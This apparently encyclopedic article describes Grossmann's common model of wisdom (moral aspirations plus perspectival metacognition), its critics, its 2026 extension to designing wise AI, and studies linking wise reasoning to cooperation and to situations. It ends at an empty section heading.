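# Igor Grossmann's common model of wisdom and its extension to AI

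## What the common model of wisdom says and how it was made

The common wisdom model is a definition of wisdom that ten researchers published in 2020 in the hope that all scientists who study wisdom could use it. Under this definition, a wise person has certain moral aims and reasons in certain ways about problems that affect other people. Igor Grossmann, who led the work, is a professor of psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada and directs its Wisdom and Culture Lab. He and his co-authors, including computer scientists, have since argued that the same definition can guide the design of AI systems.

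The reasoning half of the model is a kind of metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. An accountant who distrusts a total and adds up the column again is using metacognition to reach a right answer. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi, Grossmann and colleagues, distinguishes this ordinary checking from perspectival metacognition, which means managing and integrating different perspectives on a situation, including one's own. People need it for quarrels and hard choices, where several viewpoints have merit and no calculation can settle which should prevail. Its components include intellectual humility (awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge) and the balancing of viewpoints.

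### The theories it had to reconcile

Before 2020, researchers did not agree on what kind of thing wisdom was. In the Berlin model, which Paul Baltes and colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, wisdom is expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, including how to handle uncertainty. Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory focuses more on how people use their knowledge. In his theory, wise people use it for a common good, balancing their own interests against those of other people and the wider setting.

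Monika Ardelt objected that the Berlin group was studying a body of knowledge when it should have been studying wise people. She built a questionnaire instead, with a cognitive part (understanding human life), a reflective part (seeing events from several perspectives) and an affective part (sympathy and compassionate love), as described in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021). Neo-Piagetian researchers extended Jean Piaget's study of children's thinking into adulthood. Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) credits the research on mature adult thought with two ideas that the Berlin model built on: recognizing what one doesn't know and integrating opposing viewpoints.

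### The Toronto meeting and the definition

A group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to look for a common position. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) say that they resolved their disputes through discussion, guided by a survey of scientists in the field. According to the 2022 article *Wisdom in the digital age*, the survey covered how psychologists and moral scientists who study wisdom understand and measure it. Their definitions most often included moral aspirations and certain aspects of metacognition.

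The model does not simply follow those votes. In *Only Half the Story*, Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020) note that self-transcendence, by which they mean a shift of attention away from oneself and a sense that all life is connected, came third or fourth among the experts' characterizations of wisdom. The task force left it out, and Aldwin and colleagues complain that it dismissed such philosophical aspects as too hard to measure. So the task force was also choosing based on what psychologists could study.

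The journal *Psychological Inquiry* published the article with nine critical commentaries and a reply by four of the ten authors. *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*, Journal Entries' page for a podcast interview, reprints the definition of wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing". The authors use "excellence in social-cognitive processing" to mean perspectival metacognition applied to problems whose outcome affects other people. "Morally-grounded" refers to the other half of the model, which they call moral grounding or moral aspirations.

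### The moral half

Moral grounding consists of three connected aims: balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth as opposed to dishonesty, and an orientation toward shared humanity, which means roughly that strangers and opponents count as people too. When the University of Waterloo announced the model, it listed "focus on the common good" instead of the article's balance of interests. The two are not quite the same, since a nurse who turns down a sixth double shift may be balancing interests well without contributing to the common good.

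The authors call the three "aspirational goals". A person can aim well at a goal while thinking a problem through and still miss it. This fits the model, which its authors acknowledge in their reply is mainly about wise thinking in a context and only secondarily about action. A mediator who tries honestly for a fair settlement but misjudges what one side can afford could still have reasoned wisely. If wisdom required good results, being wise would depend on luck. The drawback is that aims are much harder to observe than conduct, and people tend to report flattering ones.

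The moral half of the definition excludes people who reason skillfully toward bad ends. Suppose a fraudster befriends a lonely widower. The fraudster works out how the widower, his daughter and his bank will each see a large transfer, keeps track of what there is still to find out, and adjusts the story to suit each listener. This is excellent perspective-taking, but the fraudster fails on all three moral aims and so is not wise under the 2020 definition. Aristotle similarly distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is praiseworthy or unscrupulous depending on the goal. Aldwin and colleagues dislike much else in the model but welcome its emphasis on morality, because a psychopath may be knowledgeable and efficient at committing genocide, and nobody should call that wisdom.

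The definition excludes the fraudster, but it is less clear whether such a person could fully have the reasoning half, perspectival metacognition, because the authors do not settle how it and the moral half affect each other. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, find three different answers in the article. At first the halves look independent, so there should be "Machiavellian" manipulators with the skill but no morals, and well-meaning blunderers with morals but no skill. Elsewhere, moral aspirations motivate people to use perspectival metacognition. In other passages, morality depends on perspectival metacognition, which can override the impulse to protect one's own interests.

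Anyone who hopes to teach wisdom needs to know which of these is right. If good perspective-taking reduces selfishness by itself, a course in reasoning might be enough. If the halves are independent, the same course could make some students better at fraud.

Johnson and colleagues later suggested one way the model's two halves might connect. When people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or when third parties care about their reputation, putting the common good first may be the most effective policy even for the self-interested. That seems plausible for a shopkeeper in a small town, but it gives little reason to cooperate to a fraudster who moves on after each victim. Even where it gives people a reason to act cooperatively, it doesn't explain why they would come to hold the moral aims.

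### Is the morality too vague?

Lees and Young also call the definition of moral aspirations vague. (Their main complaint is that the model leaves out theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel.) An example from the 2020 article shows the difficulty with the definition. Someone has to catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding, and the only way to get a ticket is to steal one from a distracted traveller who looks rich enough not to miss the money. In the article, an unwise person just applies the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser person also considers loyalty to the friend.

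Suppose the wiser person now consults the three aims. Balancing interests might favour the theft, since the traveller loses little and the couple would lose a lot, or it might rule the theft out, since the traveller never agreed to give anything up for the wedding. Shared humanity extends to everyone involved, and the pursuit of truth is barely relevant unless somebody later asks what happened. The aims identify what to care about but not how much weight to give each thing.

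Kristjánsson and colleagues make the same point more generally. People can balance interests through a virtue of justice, loyalty to their own group, legal rights and duties, or an exchange of favours, and these lead to very different conduct. They also think the 2020 article's use of the word "prosocial" doesn't help. Someone who unthinkingly follows a friend into a good deed behaves prosocially without showing moral judgment, and justified anger at a wrongdoer can be moral even when it upsets people.

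Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied to the commentaries in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*. They tried to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how it relates to metacognition, and said they preferred virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to ethical theories built on rules or consequences. Kristjánsson and colleagues found that the reply repeated the three aims without deepening them. Grossmann conceded much of this in a separate piece on the co-authors' remaining differences, calling the moral grounding "underspecified". In the same piece, Ardelt asked for a more distinct focus on compassionate love, and Justin Brienza, another co-author, doubted that wisdom requires moral grounding at all, "even in theory".

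The authors' best defence for being vague about morality is probably that they wanted a common denominator, and a statement that both Ardelt and Brienza can sign is not going to say much about it. But a researcher who wants to score someone's moral grounding still has to decide what to count.

### Emotion

Critics also object that the model leaves out feelings. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) agrees that moral grounding and perspectival metacognition are at the core of wisdom, but doubts that they are enough for someone who has just discovered a partner's affair. Such a person has to cope with anger and shame before they can start to balance viewpoints. Glück also cites a 2010 survey in which 30 wisdom experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics on a nine-point scale. Empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, both near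 the top. Glück's wider objection is that the model describes wise reasoning better than wise behaviour.

In the task force's own survey, no respondents thought emotional intelligence was sufficient for wisdom, and only a few thought it was necessary. They most often regarded it as a correlate. The two surveys are compatible because a trait can be important to wisdom without being part of its definition.

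In their reply, Grossmann and his colleagues asked the critics which emotional aspect they had in mind. They argued that perspectival metacognition already covers emotion regulation, and that empathy is more or less perspective-taking under another name. Glück had anticipated this answer and warned that components stretched to include so much would become very broad and no longer fit their labels. Kristjánsson and colleagues add that perspective-taking can reveal how other people see a matter without revealing the most appropriate way to see it. A jealous husband may understand that his wife finds his suspicion absurd and still feel it. Grossmann seems to have shifted his position a little since. The 2024 encyclopedia entry includes emotion regulation among the things wise people do, and leaves open whether empathy is an element of wisdom or something distinct.

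### The argument from phronesis

Kristjánsson and colleagues have an alternative to offer. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the intellectual virtue of deciding well about moral matters in a particular situation. Their version of it has four functions:

- noticing what is ethically important in a situation
- weighing virtues against each other when they conflict, as honesty and compassion often do
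- holding a "blueprint", a general understanding of what makes a life go well
- bringing emotions into line with a reasoned view of the situation

They argue that a theory of wisdom should explain what gets a person from judgment to action, since psychologists have known for decades that people's level of moral reasoning predicts their moral conduct only weakly. In their view, perspectival metacognition can't explain this, because seeing a dispute from several sides gives nobody a reason to act. The moral aspirations would have to supply the motivation, and the critics consider them too thin. Phronesis has two sources of motivation. Each virtue brings its own emotions (a just person wants people to get what they deserve), and the blueprint adds a standing wish to live well.

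This criticism is strong, because the common model says little about how aims turn into acts. The evidence for the proposed alternative is weaker. In a pilot study, the team measured the four functions and found that they were statistically related to one general phronesis factor, which was related to a separate measure of prosociality. The team used prosociality as a stand-in for moral behaviour, although they insist in the same article that prosocial and moral are different things. They expect phronesis to predict moral behaviour better than existing wisdom measures do, but in 2021 they listed that comparison as future work.

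Kristjánsson and colleagues' model of phronesis also comes with a commitment to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A consensus document could hardly make that commitment, because many psychologists would reject it. Kristjánsson and colleagues allow that there may be room for both models, the common one for studying moral thinking and theirs for studying morally motivated action.

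### How far researchers agree, and what their agreement can show

In August and September 2021, the organizers of an International Wisdom Summit asked scholars in psychology, moral philosophy, education and cognitive science how wisdom and morality are related. *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* (Grossmann, 2021) reports answers from 135 of them. Almost half said that morality is necessary for wisdom, and about a quarter called it a precursor. Very few thought morality sufficient for wisdom, while one in six thought wisdom sufficient for morality. Among the 92 people who answered a further question, more than half said that wisdom depends on moral intentions, and somewhat fewer than half said that it depends on moral actions. The greater support for intentions fits a model built on aspirations.

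Grossmann acknowledges that the survey was not a systematic review and did not claim to cover everyone's opinion. He also notes that it went out only in English, during the pandemic and at the start of an academic year. Answers varied by field. Most moral philosophers and wisdom scholars considered morality necessary for wisdom, a larger share than in several other fields, and Grossmann wonders whether they have "skin in the game".

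Even taken at face value, "almost half" is far from a consensus on one of the model's two parts. Only 43 respondents knew the common model. They were most likely to agree with its emphasis on metacognition. They disagreed about its moral component, which some wanted described in more detail and others called irrelevant to wisdom.

Agreement among experts would also prove less than it might seem to. Expert opinion is reasonable evidence for a definition, since it shows how professionals use the word, but the result depends on which experts are consulted. Aldwin and colleagues recall a July 2008 workshop, with Ardelt among the participants, that also produced a shared definition, which included nonattachment, self-transcendence and compassion. Glück remembers that in 1999 the field in effect already had a common model, the Berlin one, and thinks research became richer once rival models appeared.

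Researchers have to measure people to find out whether the moral aims and the reasoning skills occur together, and whether having both leads to better decisions. A survey of opinion can't show either. Glück also proposes a test of the definition that doesn't rely on experts. Researchers would describe the same behaviour to ordinary readers, once as the product of cold calculation and once as the product of compassion, and ask how wise it was. If readers rated the two equally wise, that would be evidence against including moral aims in the definition.

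## Perspectival metacognition, the reasoning half of the model

People use ordinary metacognition to get something right, as when they add up a column of numbers again. According to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it also includes judging whether one can quickly recall a fact or solve a problem. People soon find out whether such judgments were correct.

Perspectival metacognition is for problems that nobody can check in this way. Suppose two sisters inherit their mother's house. One needs the money from selling it, and the other wants to keep the home they grew up in. Neither has made an error that more careful checking would reveal. Johnson and colleagues say that in such cases the goal of reasoning shifts from finding the one correct answer to seeing the situation as clearly as possible, by comparing and coordinating different interpretations.

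Intelligence doesn't guarantee this skill. In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel cite earlier studies in which wise reasoning (the use of these skills on a particular problem) was distinct from general cognitive ability and only weakly related to people's usual levels of empathy and perspective-taking. Perspective-taking only involves working out how somebody else sees things. The sisters would still have to decide how much weight each view deserves and whether to revise their own.

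Research on aging offers some support for this last distinction. In *Theory of mind and wisdom*, Rakoczy and colleagues (2017) point out that perspective-taking consistently declines in old age in studies of theory of mind, but mostly holds steady or even improves in studies of wisdom. The task force behind the common wisdom model cited this work as evidence that the two abilities are separate. But the two lines of research also approach perspective-taking differently, so the tests may explain part of the contrast.

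### From four components to six

The 2020 article divided perspectival metacognition into four components. Johnson and colleagues list six.

| 2020 | 2026 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and doesn't know |
| Context adaptability | Context adaptability | Noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others |
| Multiple perspectives | Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view |
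| Balance of viewpoints | Viewpoint balancing | Recognizing and integrating conflicting interests |
| (none) | Scenario flexibility | Considering the different ways events could unfold |
| (none) | Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to other people's expertise |

The original four are largely unchanged except for their names. Scenario flexibility is older than the table suggests, because Grossmann's 2017 questionnaire already covered whether people had considered several ways a situation could develop. The real addition is epistemic deference, which requires more than humility. A homeowner who admits to knowing nothing about wiring but still overrules the electrician shows humility without deference.

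A larger change is in the definition of wisdom. In their glossary, Johnson and colleagues define it as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, without mentioning moral aims. Elsewhere in the article, they say that wisdom involves more than metacognition and that most models also treat concern for others as central.

### What the skills are for

Glück thought that the 2020 model described wise solutions very well, and wanted a further model to explain how people arrive at them. The 2026 article goes some way towards one. It starts from intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic techniques such as optimization cannot solve. A problem can be intractable in at least seven ways:

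- The values at stake have no common scale. Willa's children are fighting about money, and she has to weigh the money against their relationship as siblings.
- The outcome may change what the person wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't rely on their present preferences, because parenthood may alter them.
- Nobody can list the possible outcomes. Ron, a political consultant, can't foresee everything that might cost his candidate the election.
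- Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, as with the weather for an outdoor wedding months away.
- The underlying process keeps changing. A shopkeeper's old sales records become a poor guide when new people move into the neighbourhood.
- The situation is far outside a person's experience. Daphne, a cardiologist, has a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand.
- The best answer exists, but finding it would take impossible amounts of computation. A couple seating 150 wedding guests can't compare every arrangement.

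Willa, Ron and Daphne are the article's own examples. The seating plan shows that intractable problems aren't limited to disagreements between people. Even if the couple agree about what makes a good table, there are too many arrangements to check. So intractability alone doesn't explain why wisdom needs skills for handling perspectives in particular.

People approach these problems with object-level strategies, which are procedures that produce a candidate answer. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb that use only a little of the available information, such as "prioritize family relationships". Others are narratives, as when Ron imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the defeat. Others are formal procedures, such as the risk scores that Daphne calculates for her patients. Because heuristics ignore most of the data, people who use them are less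 likely to mistake noise for a pattern, and sometimes they do better than they would with a full analysis.

But people have many such strategies, and they conflict. A nurse might have until Friday to accept a job in another city. If she follows "look before you leap", she will visit the city first and perhaps lose the job, but if she follows "he who hesitates is lost", she will accept today. Each proverb is good advice in some situations, but she can't tell from the proverbs alone when to use which.

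In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Grossmann and Weststrate apply this idea to wisdom research as a whole. One group of researchers has studied folk theories of wisdom, including proverbs, stories and admired people, while another has studied the mechanisms of wise judgment, and the two groups have had little contact. Grossmann and Weststrate propose that folk theories supply candidate strategies and that people use perspectival metacognition to choose among them in a particular context. Someone in trouble might ask what an admired grandmother would have done. That can work well for a family quarrel, but the grandmother never had to decide whether to take a genetic test for an incurable disease. The preprint *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* similarly argues that exemplars, shortcuts and habits often fail when a problem is ill-defined or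 a decision will transform the person making it.

The synthesis also restores knowledge, which the Berlin researchers cared about and the 2020 definition left out. Even a person with superb metacognition needs to know some strategies to choose from.

### The three control jobs

According to Johnson and colleagues, people have to do three things to manage their strategies. They seek inputs, because even a simple rule requires information, and Ron's scenarios are worthless if his facts are wrong. They resolve conflicts when strategies give incompatible answers. And they monitor outcomes to check that the chosen strategy hasn't produced something absurd or harmful. Willa's usual advice to compromise would fail that check if one of her children were taking advantage of the other.

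The components of perspectival metacognition contribute to these jobs, often in combination. For example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, shows intellectual humility when she recognizes that she doesn't understand her patient's symptoms and that her usual strategies don't suit the case. She then gets new inputs through perspective seeking, by consulting a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

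She now has to resolve a conflict between trusting her own judgment and trusting an expert's. She considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability). She decides that nothing does, and adopts his view (epistemic deference). The article's example ends there, but she would still have to monitor the outcome. If his view implied a dose that was dangerous for someone of the patient's age, she should reconsider.

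The example is easy to follow partly because it has a right answer. Something is causing the symptoms, and later tests may show whether the colleague was right. That makes it closer to ordinary metacognition than Willa's problem. Every patient is unusual in some way, and Johnson and colleagues don't explain the hardest step, which is how Daphne knows which peculiarities matter.

### The theory-of-mind objection

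Daphne has to form some idea of what her colleague knows, which takes theory of mind (inferring what others think and feel). Lees and Young object that the 2020 article restricts perspectival metacognition to thinking about one's own thinking, and mentions theory of mind only to distinguish it from perspectival metacognition.

Lees and Young return to the traveller who could steal a train ticket to deliver a friend's wedding rings. They ask how the wiser person came to think of loyalty at all. Perhaps this person realized that the friend would feel let down, or imagined how an onlooker would behave. Perhaps they remembered people resenting their disloyalty, or remembered being hurt by someone else's disloyalty and realized that it hurts others too. All of these involve theory of mind. The only alternative they can find is that the person learned about loyalty from a book or a lesson, but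 that looks much like the mechanical rule-following that the example was meant to contrast with wisdom.

Their list of explanations is incomplete, because someone who promised to bring the rings can remember the promise without guessing at anyone's feelings. But the broader objection seems right, since people can't weigh the viewpoint of someone they are about to rob without some idea of what that viewpoint is.

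Lees and Young think that the omission also prevents the model from explaining how its two halves connect. According to one theory in moral psychology, people judge acts to be wrong because they perceive harm to another mind. If perspectival metacognition included theory of mind, better reasoning might then lead to more moral concern. Lees and Young adopt this theory only for illustration, since researchers still dispute whether perceiving harm causes the moral judgment or the reverse. They also predict that wise people should be more accurate about what others think and feel, but in 2020 they knew of no study that had tested this directly.

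In their reply to critics, Grossmann and colleagues discussed the link between the model's two halves. They also addressed the confusion that arises when researchers use one name for different things or different names for the same thing, which is a real risk with the term "perspective-taking".

Johnson and colleagues define the role of theory of mind more precisely in the 2026 article. They accept that cooperation requires it, but they treat it as a set of object-level strategies. People imagine themselves in another person's position, or they assume the other person is rational and work out what a rational person would do. They then need metacognition to choose between conflicting guesses and to notice when they know too little about the other person to guess.

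It is sensible to place theory of mind there, but doing so doesn't connect the reasoning to the moral aims, because the fraudster could accurately infer what the widower thinks and feels and still not care about him at all.

### Do wise reasoners treat other people better?

If these skills come with concern for others, people who reason wisely should cooperate and give more. But several experiments had found that people become less cooperative when they think things over. In *Deliberation Erodes Cooperative Behavior*, Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017) reported this effect even towards competing groups. Grossmann and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how people deliberate, and tested this in three online experiments published in 2017.

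The participants played a public goods game. Each of four anonymous players received 40 cents and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes a cent gets only half a cent back, although the group gains. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 80 cents, but a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends up with a dollar.

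In the first experiment, 634 people also answered 22 questions about how they had thought through a recent difficult experience with a friend. The researchers told some to decide how much to put in the pot within ten seconds, others to take at least ten seconds, and gave the rest no instruction. Among those who had to wait, people whose answers scored higher on wise reasoning contributed more. The scores made no detectable difference in the other two groups. Waiting seemed to make low scorers less generous, although that result was borderline (p = .051), and the apparent increase among high scorers could easily have been chance (p = .177).

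This correlation doesn't show that wise reasoning caused the larger contributions, because the researchers couldn't assign people a wise-reasoning score. In the other two experiments, they instead assigned some people to take an outside observer's viewpoint, which is one ingredient of wise reasoning. They asked 547 people to think about the game either in the first person or, using their own names, in the third person. For another 464, they put "bird's-eye view" or "here and now" in a banner on the survey page. People who took longer to decide gave less in the first-person and "here and now" groups, but there was no significant link between decision time and giving in the observer groups. Across the three experiments, the effects were small to moderate, between 0.17 and 0.44 standard deviations.

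The researchers assigned viewpoints at random in these experiments, but participants mostly chose how long to take, and slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways. When the researchers imposed a delay at random in the third experiment, it had no significant direct effect on contributions under either banner, although a further analysis suggested an indirect effect through the extra time people took. The participants were paid online workers, many probably familiar with such games, who played once with strangers for small sums. The researchers did not manipulate intellectual humility or the other components. They conclude that wise reasoners who act spontaneously are no more generous than anyone else.

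### The nine-country study

A much larger preregistered study tested whether the link holds outside such games. In *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior*, Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13,500 people in nine European countries. Each participant decided how to divide €100 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that funds climate projects. The researchers carried out the decisions of a random 1 percent, so the choice could cost participants real money. Participants also reported other behaviour, such as giving blood, voting, volunteering and following pandemic rules.

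The researchers measured wise reasoning in two ways, each in only part of the sample. They asked 3,527 people about a past personal conflict and 8,004 people about how they had just made their donation decision. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure donated about 0.08 standard deviations more, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the second donated 0.13 more. The second measure may partly reflect generous people explaining a choice they had just made. The first avoids that problem, and it was also related to every self-reported behaviour, from 0.05 standard deviations for voting to 0.20 for following pandemic rules.

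These relationships are weak. Wise reasoning accounted for between 0.6 and 1.6 percent of the variation in donations that other factors left unexplained. *Wisdom to give*, a later preprint on the same study, describes the link as equal in magnitude to the combined effect of socioeconomic markers. In the 2024 figures, the comparison depends heavily on the behaviour. Wise reasoning predicted volunteering better than gender, age, education and income together, but those four predicted voting far better.

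Some of the association might be built into the questionnaires, since one of their five parts is about seeking compromise, which is close to cooperation. However, all five parts were related to prosocial behaviour to a similar degree. The association also mostly remained after Andor and colleagues adjusted for trust, individualism and other characteristics, except in the case of voting. Such adjustments can't rule out every other explanation, and people who overstate how well they reason may also overstate how much they volunteer, though this is less of a concern for the donations. The participants came from an opt-in survey panel, so they may not represent their countries, and nobody knows whether the results extend beyond Europe.

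To test causation, Andor and colleagues randomly gave participants one of two types of prompt just before the donation decision. Some were prompted to take an observer's perspective, and others to take the perspective of someone who would benefit from the project. The observer prompts did not increase donations. The researchers had planned to use the random prompts to estimate how far wise reasoning causes giving, but dropped the analysis because the association hardly differed between the groups. They concluded that the link reflects stable differences between people, and they question whether brief prompts meant to increase wisdom can make people more generous.

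A simpler problem with the test is that the prompts barely changed how people reasoned. Participants given an observer prompt reported slightly wiser reasoning than those given no prompt, but not detectably wiser reasoning than those who took the beneficiary's perspective. The result therefore doesn't show whether a larger improvement in reasoning would increase giving. The beneficiary prompt led to slightly higher donations than the observer prompts did. Andor and colleagues attribute this to something other than wisdom, such as heightened self-interest, but Lees and Young could reasonably attribute it to theory of mind.

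In an exploratory analysis in the later preprint, the link between perspectival metacognition and prosocial behaviour was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who include strangers in their sense of self. If the finding about strangers holds up in a study designed to test it, the reasoning skills may mainly help people act on the concern they already have for others. A course in reasoning alone would then do little for people who lack that concern.

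## How wise reasoning varies with the situation and how it is measured

People often picture wisdom as a quality that a few rare sages, such as Confucius or Gandhi, show in every situation. In *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (2019), Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes complain that many psychologists have worked from a similar image. These psychologists study people whom others have nominated as wise, or they give each participant a single questionnaire and treat the score as a fixed property of that person.

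Grossmann argues instead that wisdom depends on the situation as well as the person. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) draws together diary studies, experiments and comparisons between cultures, and concludes that the same person may reason wisely in one situation and poorly in the next. One of its central claims is that people reason less wisely when a situation focuses them on themselves. Some people may still be wiser on average, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultivating Wisdom at Work* infers from one of the diary studies that an office intern may sometimes decide more wisely than a senior supervisor.

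### Scoring an answer

To compare reasoning across situations, researchers need a way to score it. Grossmann's group has asked people to talk through problems from the American advice column "Dear Abby". In one letter, the writer's parents-in-law died six years ago and still have no headstone. Their daughter has now ordered an expensive one without consulting her two brothers, one of whom is the writer's husband, and expects them to pay their share. The writer thinks the brothers owe nothing, but expects that their sister will never let them forget it if they refuse.

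Participants think aloud about the letter while an interviewer asks what will happen next, why it will happen that way and what should be done. Coders then rate the answers for features of perspectival metacognition such as intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives, recognition that things may change, and the search for compromise. One participant who scored low on intellectual humility predicted hard feelings but was sure that the brothers "will break down and help pay for it". A high-scoring participant noticed that the letter doesn't give the final price, and said that the outcome depends on "the personalities of the people involved, which I don't know".

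The confident participant may have been right about the brothers, but coders rate how people reason, so they don't need to know who paid for the headstone.

They do have to decide what counts as good reasoning, though, and for compromise that involves a moral judgment. In one of Grossmann's examples, a low-scoring participant thought Dawn should pay the bill herself if she went ahead without her brothers' agreement. Plenty of thoughtful people would agree. The matching high scorer expected the brothers to contribute something, even if it was less than Dawn wanted. The common wisdom model leaves open how to weigh competing interests, but this coding favours compromise.

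### Asking about one remembered conflict

Coding interview answers is slow and expensive, and researchers use different coding rules for different kinds of problem, which makes the scores hard to compare. Questionnaires are cheaper, but people tend to flatter themselves when answering general questions about wisdom. One scale includes the statement "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". People humble enough to notice how often they fail to do this will score lower than people who never notice.

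Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to reduce this problem. Participants recall one recent conflict, such as one with a friend or a workmate. They reconstruct where and when it happened, how it unfolded, and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements about what they did at the time, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Some of the statements are about putting themselves in the other person's shoes or trying to see the conflict as an uninvolved person would. The idea is that people find it easier to remember one argument accurately than to summarize years of them.

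The researchers tested the scale on 4,463 people. Scores appeared independent of self-deception and of the wish to make a good impression, unlike scores on general wisdom questionnaires. This is an improvement, but it doesn't prove that people remember their reasoning correctly. For example, a man may recall considering his wife's side during an argument when he actually first considered it the next morning.

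The choice of method also affects who scores as wise. Glück and Weststrate (2022) report in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that different measures of wisdom usually correlate at no more than .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Depending on the measure, researchers have found that wisdom rises with age, falls with age, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or is unrelated to age.

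### How consistent are people?

Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, had adults keep an online diary for nine days. Each day, participants described their most significant challenge, such as a quarrel or a stressful situation at work, and answered questions about how they had reasoned about it. The average correlation between days was only .20, so a person's score on one day weakly predicted their score on another. But people's average scores on odd-numbered days correlated at .48 with their average scores on even-numbered days.

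Both figures make sense if people differ in a stable way but vary a lot around their own average. For example, a late bus may affect when a commuter arrives on any one morning more than the commuter's character does, but over a month the punctual commuters stand out. Personality psychologists can therefore treat a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with an average and a spread.

If scores from single days correlate at *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of a *k*-day average is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = .20, reliability rises from .20 for one day to about .69 for the average of nine. This is why Grossmann recommends at least nine observations before drawing conclusions about a person's general wisdom. The same reasoning predicts a correlation of about .53 between the averages of five odd days and four even days, close to the .48 the researchers found.

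About 81 percent of the variation in diary scores was within people, compared with about 65 percent in a set of similar studies of the main personality traits. Situations don't account for all of this, because a short, imprecise measure also makes people look inconsistent. When 290 people completed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale twice, at least two years apart, their scores correlated at .48, much more strongly than scores from two days in the same diary. Brienza and colleagues think this is probably because their scale is longer and more reliable. So the figure of .20 probably exaggerates how changeable people are. Better evidence that situations matter is that the diary scores varied systematically, with people reasoning more wisely about challenges that involved others than about those that didn't.

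Even people with a reputation for wisdom reason more wisely on some occasions than on others. Researchers in the Austrian province of Carinthia asked the public, through newspapers and radio, to nominate wise people, and then interviewed the nominees on different days about difficult experiences. Different aspects of wisdom were closely related within an interview (.70), but scores from different days correlated at only .30. A nominee who showed humility in one interview was likely to consider other viewpoints in it too, but might do neither in the next. The correlation between days could be low even if the nominees were wiser than their neighbours, because people who are all fairly wise would differ little from one another.

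### Is there a single trait?

The aspects of wisdom are strongly linked, which suggests that one underlying quality might produce them all, as an infection produces both fever and a cough. Alternatively, they might be separate but affect each other, forming a network. For example, admitting ignorance might lead someone to ask for another person's view, and hearing that view might suggest a compromise.

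In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) compared these accounts using data from 499 North American adults. Over a year, participants repeatedly described bad experiences and reported how far they had shown intellectual humility, recognized uncertainty and change, considered other perspectives and looked for compromise. A network model fitted the answers better than models with an underlying trait. Participants' use of these features was also less stable over time than their personality or well-being.

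The researchers, including Grossmann, also found that differences between people did not match changes within a person. In the earlier diary study, for example, people were more forgiving when they reasoned more wisely than usual, but those who reasoned more wisely on average were not more forgiving than others. A researcher who only compared people with each other would have missed the link.

These results are evidence against a single trait called wisdom, so they make it harder to justify adding up the features into one score, as most of the studies do. People can still differ in stable ways, since someone can consistently tend towards humility without also tending towards compromise. The network model's better fit also doesn't prove that one feature causes another.

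The study also found, less expectedly, that when people reported more distress and more self-distancing than usual, they tended to report more of the wise features three months later. Self-distancing means viewing one's own situation as an outside observer would. The order of events makes it more plausible that these experiences contribute to wiser reasoning, although something else could have affected both. Evidence that follows people over time is unusual in this field. *Wisdom in time*, a systematic review by Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025), found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops came from data that didn't follow anyone over time.

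### A friend's betrayal and one's own

Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested the effect of self-focus in a 2014 article on what they call Solomon's paradox, after the king who was known for wise judgment but seems to have been much less wise in parts of his own life. They randomly assigned people to imagine that an infidelity or another betrayal of trust had happened either to a close friend or to themselves. Everyone then described how the relationship might develop.

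People reasoned more wisely about a friend's betrayal than about their own, and the difference appeared in every feature the researchers measured. In two of the experiments, the researchers also told some participants to think in the first person and others to think in the third person, as if about somebody else. People who thought about their own betrayal in the third person reasoned roughly as wisely as those who thought about a friend's.

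Some of the difference between self and friend could be reasonable, since people usually know less about a friend's relationship and should be less confident about it. But that can't explain the effect of the pronouns, because changing "I" to "she" doesn't change what a person knows. The experiment suggests that people often have the skills to reason wisely but don't use them on their own problems.

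But an imagined betrayal is much less painful than a real one. Later experiments were closer to real life. In one, couples with an unresolved conflict pictured it from their own perspective or an outsider's, then discussed it for ten minutes. Those who had taken the outsider's view wrote about the conflict afterwards with more attention to the other person's perspective and to compromise.

### Training people to step back

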